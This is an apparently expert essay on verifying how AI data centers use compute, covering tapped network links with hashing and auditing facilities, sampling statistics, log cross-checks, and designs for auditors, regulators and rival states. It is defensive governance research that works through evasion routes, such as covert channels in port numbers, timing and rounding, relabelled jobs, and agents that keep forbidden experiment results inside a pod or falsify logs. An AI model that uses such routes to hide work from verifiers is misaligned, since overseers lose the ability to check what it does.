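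Hashing alone would not stop an operator from running undeclared work and smuggling out the results. A program that opens an outgoing connection typically picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, for example, and the choice could encode about 15 bits of a secret message. The device therefore cleans the traffic as well as hashing it:

1. The operator's and the verifier's equipment generate random numbers together. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the equipment combines them, so neither side can choose the result.
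2. An active warden, a device that rewrites passing traffic, replaces port numbers and similar free choices with these random numbers. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right program.
3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the gaps between them.
4. A hash processor computes one hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

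The hash processor handles the operator's secrets but has to satisfy the verifier, so it seems to need a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The design uses optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber, to avoid this problem. The simplest kind is made of fused strands of glass, with no electronics, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The verifier supplies the hash processor. A splitter on the processor's output gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends, and the operator recomputes the hashes from its own data to check that the processor sent nothing else.

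The verifier's processor might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its signals. To prevent this, a device belonging to the operator receives the hashes and retransmits them as new signals. A second splitter then returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which checks that the operator didn't alter them. Each side has to trust only its own chips and the glass optics.

As with any commitment, the data behind these hashes must also be hard to guess. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, someone could find the token by trying all of the roughly 200,000 in a model's vocabulary. Hashing a hundred packets at a time creates far too many possibilities to try.

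Storage would be affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs generating 2,000 tokens a second per chip would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The paper estimates that enough hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. More efficient formatting could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

### One request from capture to verdict

Cankaya's working paper describes what happens to the hashes afterwards. Suppose the agents' software runs outside the pod that hosts their model, so the call in which they decided to submit the second optimizer run crosses a tapped link. The system would handle it as follows:

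1. The tap receives the call mixed with file transfers, remote logins and other requests. It can't tell where the call begins or ends.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side notes when the hashes arrive.
3. The operator checks the hashes and stores the contents. In its manifest, it records which hashes cover the call.
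4. Weeks later, the verifier happens to select those hashes. It sends the request over a one-way link to a closed auditing facility inside the operator's data center.
5. The operator gives the facility the contents, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
6. At least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rebuild the call from the packets. Each set checks it against the hashes and the manifest, then runs the declared model again to see whether it produces the same reply.
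7. Each set screens the call for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use. AI inspectors could read the text at this stage.
8. If all the sets agree, the facility releases a minimal verdict to both sides. The text of the call never leaves the building.

The facility can use ordinary, untrusted accelerators for the heavy computation in step 6. A small trusted computer gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the reply that the operator claims the model produced, so a compromised accelerator can't simply return the expected answer.

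The operator fails the audit if the contents are missing or don't match their hashes. Other audits can end without a verdict. If the rerun gives a different reply, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. If the sets of computers produce different results, the facility releases nothing. A rigged machine could cause such a mismatch on purpose to leak one bit of information, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how many mismatches to tolerate.

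The manifest helps the verifier choose which traffic to request. Without it, the verifier would have to request long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete file or conversation. The manifest does not have to be trustworthy, because the auditing facility checks every entry it samples. The operator can give the verifier a public version with only general labels, such as "file download", and give the details only to the facility.

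Cankaya suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, might eventually replace the facility. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would occupy about 30 GPUs for a day. But a proof that the model produced a reply doesn't show that the reply served a permitted purpose, so the screening would need a proof too.

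### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest record. If the choices are independent, the probability that all *k* are honest is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives the example of an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 samples, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the operator would be caught about 96% of the time. The total number of records doesn't affect this calculation, so 3,200 samples would work equally well for a cluster ten times larger if the false share were still 0.1%.

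*If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of the design that Cankaya reviewed in draft, gives the rule that if *n* random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false share is below 3/*n*. For 3,200 clean checks, that is about 0.09%.

The formula assumes that the facility recognizes every false record it examines. If disguised wording got past the screening software half the time, the effective share would fall to 0.05%, and the facility would catch the operator about 80% of the time with 3,200 samples.

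A single experiment is much less likely to be sampled. The optimizer experiment used 384 of the 33.6 million GPU-hours that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs provides in two weeks, so *p* is about 0.0000114. If the verifier drew 3,200 samples in proportion to GPU time over those two weeks, it would have a 3.6% chance of selecting any part of the experiment. Drawing 3,200 samples every day would raise the chance to about 40%. For a 95% chance, the verifier would need about 262,000 samples, or nearly 19,000 a day. If the operator ran about 82 such experiments in the two weeks, 3,200 samples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

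However, the tap records traffic rather than GPU time. The two training runs might send only 10 megabytes of scripts and results across the boundary, while a busy cluster of that size could send 48 petabytes of customer replies in the same two weeks. If the verifier chose hashes in proportion to traffic, 3,200 samples would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including any traffic from the experiment. The manifest would let the verifier sample training jobs more heavily, but an operator hiding the experiment would list it under customer service, among billions of genuine replies.

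### What the design takes for granted

Both designs need a closely guarded site, because a tap doesn't record data that leaves by another route. An engineer could carry results out on a memory card, and a server could transmit them as radio waves or as small disturbances on the power line. Cankaya proposes guards, inspections, filters and jamming equipment, and expects that keeping hidden signals below about a kilobit a second would be much easier than eliminating them.

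Such a limit protects against the export of a large model, which could take centuries at a kilobit a second. It does little to keep the results of the optimizer experiment from leaking. One bit is enough to report whether the new method worked, and 4 kilobytes of code describing the method would take 32 seconds to send.

The auditing facility must also be able to repeat a computation exactly. This is difficult because accelerators round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine rounded every result to a whole number. Adding 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right would give 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first would give 1,001. On an accelerator, the order can depend on how many requests the chip handles at once, so rerunning the same computation may give slightly different results and occasionally produce a different word.

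If the verifier tolerates these differences, the operator can hide messages in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, that amounts to 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is by far the largest remaining leak through the gateway, according to the paper.

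Cankaya's solution is for the operator to log everything that affects rounding: the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya has demonstrated exact simulation of this kind for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using a program not yet optimized for speed.

Training is harder to repeat than inference. As *If you can't trust, then verify* explains, the auditor has to start from the last saved model and rerun everything up to the selected moment. If a run on 100,000 chips saved its model every half hour, a single check could require up to 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same interval, a check of the 64-chip optimizer experiment would require at most 32 GPU-hours.

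The third assumption is that the operator can account for nearly all outgoing traffic. This is plausible for a data center that only serves customers. Traffic from other data centers also includes remote logins, error reports and temperature readings, which nobody can reproduce by rerunning a model. The parties could limit how much of this traffic leaves, but a research cluster probably produces more of it than one that serves customers. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, Cankaya calls training across several data centers a "tricky edge case", because the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to guard.

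### Work whose results stay inside

A boundary tap can make it harder to export the results of undeclared work, but it doesn't prevent the work. When human researchers run an experiment, the results normally have to leave the data center to reach them, but research agents may run in the same data center as their experiments. They could test a new optimizer, read the results and use it in the next training run without sending anything across the boundary.

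The tap might catch the consequences later. If the company served the improved model to outside customers, the auditing facility would need its weights to reproduce a sampled reply. If those weights weren't on the approved list, the facility would detect a violation. But if the rules allowed new models, the weights alone wouldn't show which optimizer had produced them.

Taps closer to the servers would give the verifier a better chance of noticing missing traffic. Suppose the operator claims that the 64 chips spent the six hours answering customers at full speed. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 200 bytes per token, they should have sent out about 550 gigabytes. That is only 0.06% of what the whole cluster would send, so a tap at the data-center boundary probably wouldn't reveal its absence. A tap around a pod of 256 chips would show that a quarter of the expected traffic was missing.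 The operator could say that demand was low, and the verifier could then check this explanation against the chips' power draw.

Even pod-level taps have limits, because pods are growing. Cankaya notes that some of Google's contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending traffic through a tap on the links between pods. Baker and colleagues treat network taps as one of several layers of verification, which seems right given how much activity inside a pod the taps could miss.

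### What engineers have tested

Published trials so far cover parts of these designs but not a complete gateway. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes attempts to hash the traffic on a 400-gigabit link as it arrived. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were 64 bytes. A BlueField-3 data processing unit reached only 162 gigabits a second, because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice.

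This is a more serious problem for back-end taps than for front-end ones. A data center may have more than 10,000 back-end links, and Amodo Design doubts that putting a large server on each would be acceptable. By contrast, the data processing unit could hash about 200 times the front-end traffic of 256 H100s. For the faster links, the firm plans to test field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

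The fastest methods in the test also fit poorly with the gateway design. They compute hashes with a secret key, and they are not designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding two messages with the same hash. The operator would need the key to check the verifier's hashes, but might be able to use it to replace the stored contents unnoticed. BLAKE3, a hash function that needs no key, kept up with the link only when packets were 9,000 bytes long.

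Amodo Design says the most important open question is how to define the hashed data so that the operator can reproduce it exactly. According to *Fides*, an open-source simulation of a hashing tap, Amodo has rated most of the 17 pieces of work that a full system would need as "not started" or "not on track".

The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart suggested are simpler and may be ready sooner. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits hindered training while allowing inference. It also describes a 2026 prototype in which Amodo used data processing units to limit the traffic of individual server trays. These limits don't require stored contents, a manifest or an auditing facility. They would slow the optimizer experiment, which has to spread its 64 chips over several trays, but they wouldn't affect an experiment small enough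 to fit on one tray.

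## Combining layers in three worked choices

No layer records an experiment's purpose in a form that the operator can't rewrite, so a verifier has to combine several layers. The table compares the options for an AI company that runs its own data center.

| Observation point | What it shows | Who can falsify it | What escapes it | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration layer | Agents' goals, tool use and conclusions | The company's engineers, and agents with too many permissions | Work by people, and agents on unlogged software | Yes, but full text is often off by default |
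| Inference gateway or engine | Text of model calls, caller, model version | The company's engineers | Training runs, and calls to hidden copies of a model | Yes |
| Job scheduler | Jobs, servers, hours | Its administrators | Work started without it, and separate experiments inside one job | Yes |
| Hypervisor and control plane | Virtual machines, their hours, sometimes their programs | Whoever runs the servers | Programs on bare or confidential machines | Yes, mainly in rented data centers |
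| Accelerator | Activity counts, and perhaps one day signed records of code and weights | Staff who control the software that reads the chip, or the manufacturer | Who ordered the work, and why | Counters yes, sealed log no |
| Power sensor on the chip's cable | Whether the chip is probably training | Staff who disguise the workload or bypass the sensor | Research that consists of inference | In trials on single chips |
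| Management controller | Each server's power draw, parts and restarts | Hardware staff | Nearly everything about the software | Device yes, no published trial for this use |
| Data processing unit | Traffic volumes and addresses, remote storage | Infrastructure staff | Traffic inside a server or rack, and on other networks | Device yes, no published trial for this use |
| Network tap | Hashes of the data on a cable | Staff who send data by another route | Work whose data never crosses the cable | Parts of it, in trials |

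The company writes every record that states the purpose of the work. The two instruments a verifier could most easily own, the power sensor and the tap, are still in trials. A verifier who needs an answer this year therefore has to rely mainly on the company's records and check them against one another.

### Linking the records

Two records can contradict each other only if the verifier knows that they concern the same event. Four links connect most of the stack:

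1. **Job number to device.** The scheduler lists the servers that ran a job, and an inventory lists the serial numbers of the accelerators in each server. The inventory needs dates, because technicians replace and move chips.
2. **Device and time to model call.** A service that answers model calls is itself a long job on particular servers. If the inference engine notes which server answered each call, a verifier can look up what a given chip was answering at a given minute.
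3. **Model call to agent step.** The orchestration software and the gateway both store an identifier for each call, so a verifier can find the step in which an agent made it.
4. **Agent step to new job.** When an agent submits a training run, the scheduler returns a job number, which the orchestration software saves with that step.

Matching records by identifier is safer than matching them by time. In the optimizer experiment, the agent submitted its first run at 21:58:10 and called the model again at 21:58:12. If the gateway's clock was three seconds slow, a program that matched records by time alone could attach the call to the wrong step. But an operator can attach a correct-looking identifier to the wrong record, so the verifier should compare the contents as well.

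The next table follows the second of the two training runs through the layers, with invented values.

| Record | Entry | Value that leads to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration trace | Decision to submit the second run | Call c-88102 |
| Inference gateway | Call c-88102, which ends with the request "sbatch train.sh cand3" | The command |
| Orchestration trace | The same command, with the scheduler's answer | Job 730215 |
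| Job scheduler | Job 730215 on gpu105 to gpu108, 22:00 to 04:00 | Server names |
| Inventory | 32 accelerators in those servers | Serial numbers |
| Power sensors | Six hours of repeated optimizer updates on all 32 | Serial numbers and time |
| Data processing units | 8 gigabytes saved to remote storage just before 04:00, with a hash | The saved file |

A consistent chain is evidence only for the entries in it. To look for missing entries, the verifier also has to count the unmatched items at every link, such as jobs that no person or agent requested, busy chips with no job, and model calls that belong to no session.

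### Two false labels

Suppose the company relabels job 730215 as adapting an older model with 70 billion weights for a customer. The power readings would be consistent with this, because adapting a model is also training, but the storage record would not. At two bytes per weight, a fully adapted copy of the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and the job saved only 8. The company could answer that it had trained a small set of extra weights, which is a common and cheap way to adapt a model. It would then have to produce the saved file, which must match the hash, and the file would contain a complete small model. The company would also need a customer and an invoice. This assumes that the company can't rewrite the storage record too.

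Now suppose the company files both runs under safety research and prepares the lie before the work starts. It tells the agents that safety classifiers cost too much to train and asks them to find an optimizer that makes training cheaper. The agents do so. Their trace, their model calls, the scheduler's log, the power readings and the saved files are all consistent, because they are accurate except for the stated goal, which has no physical effect. The verifier might learn the truth months later if the same optimizer turned up in the code for the company's next large model.

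A better rule can make this label less important. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as harmless. A rule based on that preference could count every test of a new optimizer for language models as capabilities research, whatever its aim. An inspector could then check the label against the code without judging anyone's motives. The drawback is that a safety team that really needs a more efficient optimizer would use up part of the company's allowance.

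It would also help to ask organizations to register their research plans before they start, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests. A violation would then mean either that the reviewers misjudged a plan or that someone evaded registration, and evasion is much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

### A company that discloses its compute allocation

Companies have begun to publish rough figures of this kind. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing breaks down a half-year compute bill of $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Research and development is broader than capabilities research, since it can include safety work. Compute allocation is one of three measurements that Anthropic shares with the public in *Measurements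 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

Suppose a company promises to use no more than 20% of its GPU-hours for capabilities research in any two-week period, and hires an auditor to check. The auditor expects the company to choose categories that make it look good, and perhaps to leave out some compute that would count against it. But the auditor assumes that executives fear being caught in a false statement, and that most engineers would refuse to forge logs.

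For this level of distrust, the job scheduler and the inference engine are the best main sources. They already exist, they cover most of the hours, and a total can tolerate small errors. The auditor adds purchase and rental contracts to determine how many chips the company has, management controllers' power readings to check the hours listed as idle, and agents' traces and code for a sample of jobs. Taps and new chip firmware would take years and would mostly protect against forgery, which the auditor considers unlikely.

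The table shows how the hours might add up for a company with 100,000 GPUs.

| Source | GPU-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|
| Inventory: every chip, every hour | 33.6 million |
| Jobs in the scheduler's log | 22.8 million |
| Servers that answer model calls | 7.4 million |
| Idle time and repairs, supported by power readings | 2.4 million |
| Hours that match no record | 1.0 million |

The company reports 6.4 million hours of capabilities research, or 19% of the total. If the agreement counts unmatched hours as capabilities research, the figure rises to 22%, and the company breaks its promise unless it can account for at least 680,000 of the unmatched hours. This gives it a strong reason to keep good logs. If 2% of the sampled work that the company filed in other categories is capabilities research, the auditor would add roughly another 500,000 hours.

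Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to list the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and to estimate the error. They want companies to make these disclosures where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and using financial disclosures or direct regulation later. They expect a chief executive and board who face such consequences to check the company's figures more carefully themselves. They still see a risk of deception by executives, of conspiracies that executives don't know about, and of staff who drift into convenient classifications without deciding to deceive.

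The audit could also miss research on another company's chips and forbidden experiments as small as the optimizer test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes assurance levels that specify what auditors can and can't conclude. Here the auditor could reasonably conclude that the shares are right to within a few percentage points if the inventory is complete, but not that the company did no research of a particular kind.

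Before anyone relies on the figures, the auditor and one executive could plant 60 test jobs, half of them capabilities research with harmless-sounding names. They must keep the list of test jobs from the people and models that classify the work. If all 60 end up in the right category, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate for jobs like these is below about 5%. If only 54 do, the classification is probably too inaccurate to support a promise with a margin of one percentage point.

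The auditor should also run the whole process for a month or two before the first official disclosure, to find out how many hours usually go unmatched and why. Finally, the company could offer some of its own engineers a bonus for hiding 100,000 GPU-hours of capabilities research, 0.3% of the total, from the auditor. The methods they use would be more informative than whether they succeed. If they can hide the hours by changing a project name, the auditor has to read more code. If the engineers have to alter the inventory and get help from two other departments, the arrangement may be good enough for a company that fears exposure.

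### A regulator and a developer that rents its chips

A country might require developers to get approval for any training run of more than 10^25 operations. The developer in this case rents all its chips. The regulator suspects that the developer would hide a run or divide it up, but assumes that the cloud provider would not forge records for a customer. That assumption is easier to defend if the provider owns no part of the developer.

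The provider's rental records come first, because they let the regulator ignore most customers. At an H100's low-precision top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, 10^25 operations take

10^25 / (2 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 million GPU-hours.

Anyone who rents less than 1.4 million H100-hours, or about 1,900 H100s for a month, can't reach the limit. The regulator has to add up each customer's rentals from all providers, including rentals by subsidiaries, because a developer could otherwise stay below 1.4 million hours with each provider.

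For larger customers, the provider uses power and activity readings to classify whether chips are training, and the developer declares its training runs, including hashes of the weights at the start and end of each job. Suppose the developer declares one run of 5 million GPU-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their normal top speed, as assumed for the optimizer experiment, that is 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit. But the provider's classifier detects 7.5 million GPU-hours of training. If all of those hours belonged to the same run, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is above the limit.

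Classifier error could explain part of the difference. If the developer also used 20 million GPU-hours to serve customers and the classifier mistook 3% of them for training, 600,000 of the extra 2.5 million hours would be misclassified. The regulator would ask the developer to explain the rest with scheduler records, code and weight hashes. If no chain of hashes connects those hours to the declared run, they may be separate experiments, which the rule allows.

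In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a way to detect divided runs using what cloud providers can realistically observe. But a developer that secretly used a foreign provider, or hardware in its own building, would escape this arrangement. Every small experiment and all research that consists of model calls would escape it too, although the rule in this example doesn't forbid either. Lifland warns that such rules let algorithmic improvements accumulate while large runs wait for approval, which could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities once approval comes.

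The regulator can test this arrangement by becoming a customer. It could rent 512 GPUs through an ordinary-looking company, train a model openly, train it again while disguising the workload, and then divide a third run between two providers. The providers' managers would have to agree to such tests in general, but the staff who watch for alarms should not know the dates. The regulator would record which runs the providers reported and how long it took them.

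A second test is to compare serial numbers. Every server in the provider's rental record should appear in the developer's inventory, and vice versa. For 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, even one server that stays unmatched for more than a few days should be explained, because rental contracts are much less likely than usage logs to have accidental gaps. The hostile testers should have all the rights of a customer and plenty of time, because a developer could spend months adjusting its disguise. A second team could play a provider that wants to keep its client happy and raises the alarm threshold just enough to silence the alarms.

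### Rival states

States that deeply distrust each other can't yet rely on technical records alone. David (in Somerville), who disclaims any expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would allow the data centers to restart. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in 2025 that, with serious effort, verifying rules for data centers could be possible within a few years. One scheme it describes needs narrow-purpose hardware in each data center and a mutually verified data center for confidential checks.

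Suppose two states agree that their declared data centers will train nothing and will run only approved models, none of them for AI research. Each assumes that the other government can direct every company on its territory, alter chips and break into most software. Their agreement might combine the layers in this way:

| Layer | Its part in the arrangement |
|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and inspections | Keep anyone from bypassing the other devices |
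| Taps on the front-end links | Fix hashes of all incoming and outgoing data |
| Bandwidth limits between groups of servers | Make large training runs slow |
| A power sensor on every accelerator | Warn of training inside a group |
| The operator's own logs | Serve as a manifest, which an auditing facility checks by sampling |
| People | Report hidden sites and falsified records |

None of these layers depends on a chip that both sides trust. The operator's logs were the company auditor's main source, but here they are only claims to be checked. Cankaya wants equipment that the parties can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new accelerators. The equipment should also cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

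The human sources in the table's last row are more important than their position suggests. Of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe, three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three are chip features, network taps and analog sensors, and they expect that all of these could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives precedents for relying on people. A US program for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a country can't refuse, although no member has ever demanded one.

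The optimizer experiment is easier to find under a ban on all training than in either of the other two cases. It would be training on 64 chips, which the ban forbids, and every chip would have a sensor. The company auditor and the regulator would probably miss it, because in their cases it is a tiny amount of an otherwise permitted activity. But the sensors would first have to work on thousands of chips of different kinds, without raising so many false alarms that inspectors stop responding.

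Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into agreements like this one. Checking that training follows agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui cites a plan called AI 2040, which would begin with inference only and add verified training later. This order seems only partly sensible to me. It gets equipment into data centers sooner, but states that need to keep training may refuse to sign until the second stage is ready.

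Secret data centers are the largest remaining gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls them the most difficult challenge, and points out that once AI systems can do most research, a hidden project will need chips but not scarce human experts. Two of its suggestions could detect the results of hidden research later. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in any training the agreement still permits, and evaluators could test whether a country's models have improved more than its declared work explains.

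Inside the declared sites, an approved model could still do forbidden research in disguised wording, and agents could keep what they learn within one group of servers. Cankaya describes a way to wipe such a group, in which the verifier fills all of the group's memory with random data and then checks that the data is there, leaving no room for anything else. Wiping the chips' and servers' working memory takes tens of minutes, and wiping local disks takes hours. Wipes at unpredictable times could destroy the results of a hidden experiment before anyone used them, but they would also interrupt honest work.

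The states would need to test the arrangement for much longer than a company auditor would. With the operator's help, a few officials could load an unapproved model for an hour, start a small training run, or add false entries to the manifest, without warning the auditors. They should also plant innocent faults, such as a loose cable, a wrong software version or a deleted file, and see whether investigators find the real cause. Each side would also count the hashes for which the operator can't produce matching data. Hostile teams from both countries should get complete copies of the equipment to attack at home, as a real attacker would. The parties need to set the pass mark before they see any results, or they will negotiate over what counts as a failure.

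### Signs of failure

An arrangement that passes its tests can still get worse in use. Several patterns should prompt a new investigation:

- The share of unmatched hours rises, or stays just below the highest level that the agreement tolerates.
- Gaps keep affecting the same servers, or the hours just before a commitment is due.
- The records agree too well. Real clusters have failed jobs, clocks that disagree and entries that arrive late.
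- Work moves into categories that are hard to check, such as safety research or customer adaptation, soon after a limit takes effect.
- Staff catch planted workloads only when they know that a test is coming.
- Investigators close nearly every alarm as a technical fault, without finding the fault.
- The operator often changes its software, so a monitor like Kimpson's keeps needing new reference recordings, which the operator could contaminate.
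- The operator's models improve faster than its declared research can explain.

Most of these patterns also have innocent causes. A new cluster, for instance, can produce unmatched records for months.

### Coarse or detailed evidence

Researchers disagree about how much detail to collect first. Cankaya considers totals too coarse and wants evidence that identifies every workload. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter called this a reasonable goal for later but too much for now. The commenter argued that an early system only has to produce enough of a signal to justify a closer look, not prove what a workload was.

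The commenter proposed sorting workloads into training, inference and "potentially training", using readings that cloud providers already collect. A "potentially training" label would trigger an inspection. The commenter would make this classification the basis of an early warning system, and said that Baker and colleagues treat this kind of classification as a coarse supplement. The commenter cited Seferis and Fist as an influence and disclosed a small personal stake, having applied to join a related research project.

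Detailed evidence also has problems. Other commenters pointed out that the AI inspectors Cankaya would use to judge a workload's purpose would raise many false alarms. A patient operator could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. One commenter objected that exact reruns would slow honest work and push serious projects onto unmonitored chips. The reply was that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

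How much a coarse classifier helps a regulator depends partly on the rule. It provides much of the information needed to enforce a limit on large training runs, and it could be in use years before an auditing facility. It would be almost no help in enforcing a list of forbidden uses, because these may differ from permitted uses only in the content of the text.

Coarse classification and detailed logs also depend on each other. Random audits of detailed logs would probably miss a single experiment of 384 GPU-hours, but if a classifier flags its 64 chips, the auditor knows where to look. The auditor then needs the code and the agents' messages from that night. If the operator didn't commit to them at the time, it can fabricate them after the alarm. An agreement that begins with coarse classification should therefore require daily commitments to the detailed logs from the start, even if nobody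 can audit them yet.
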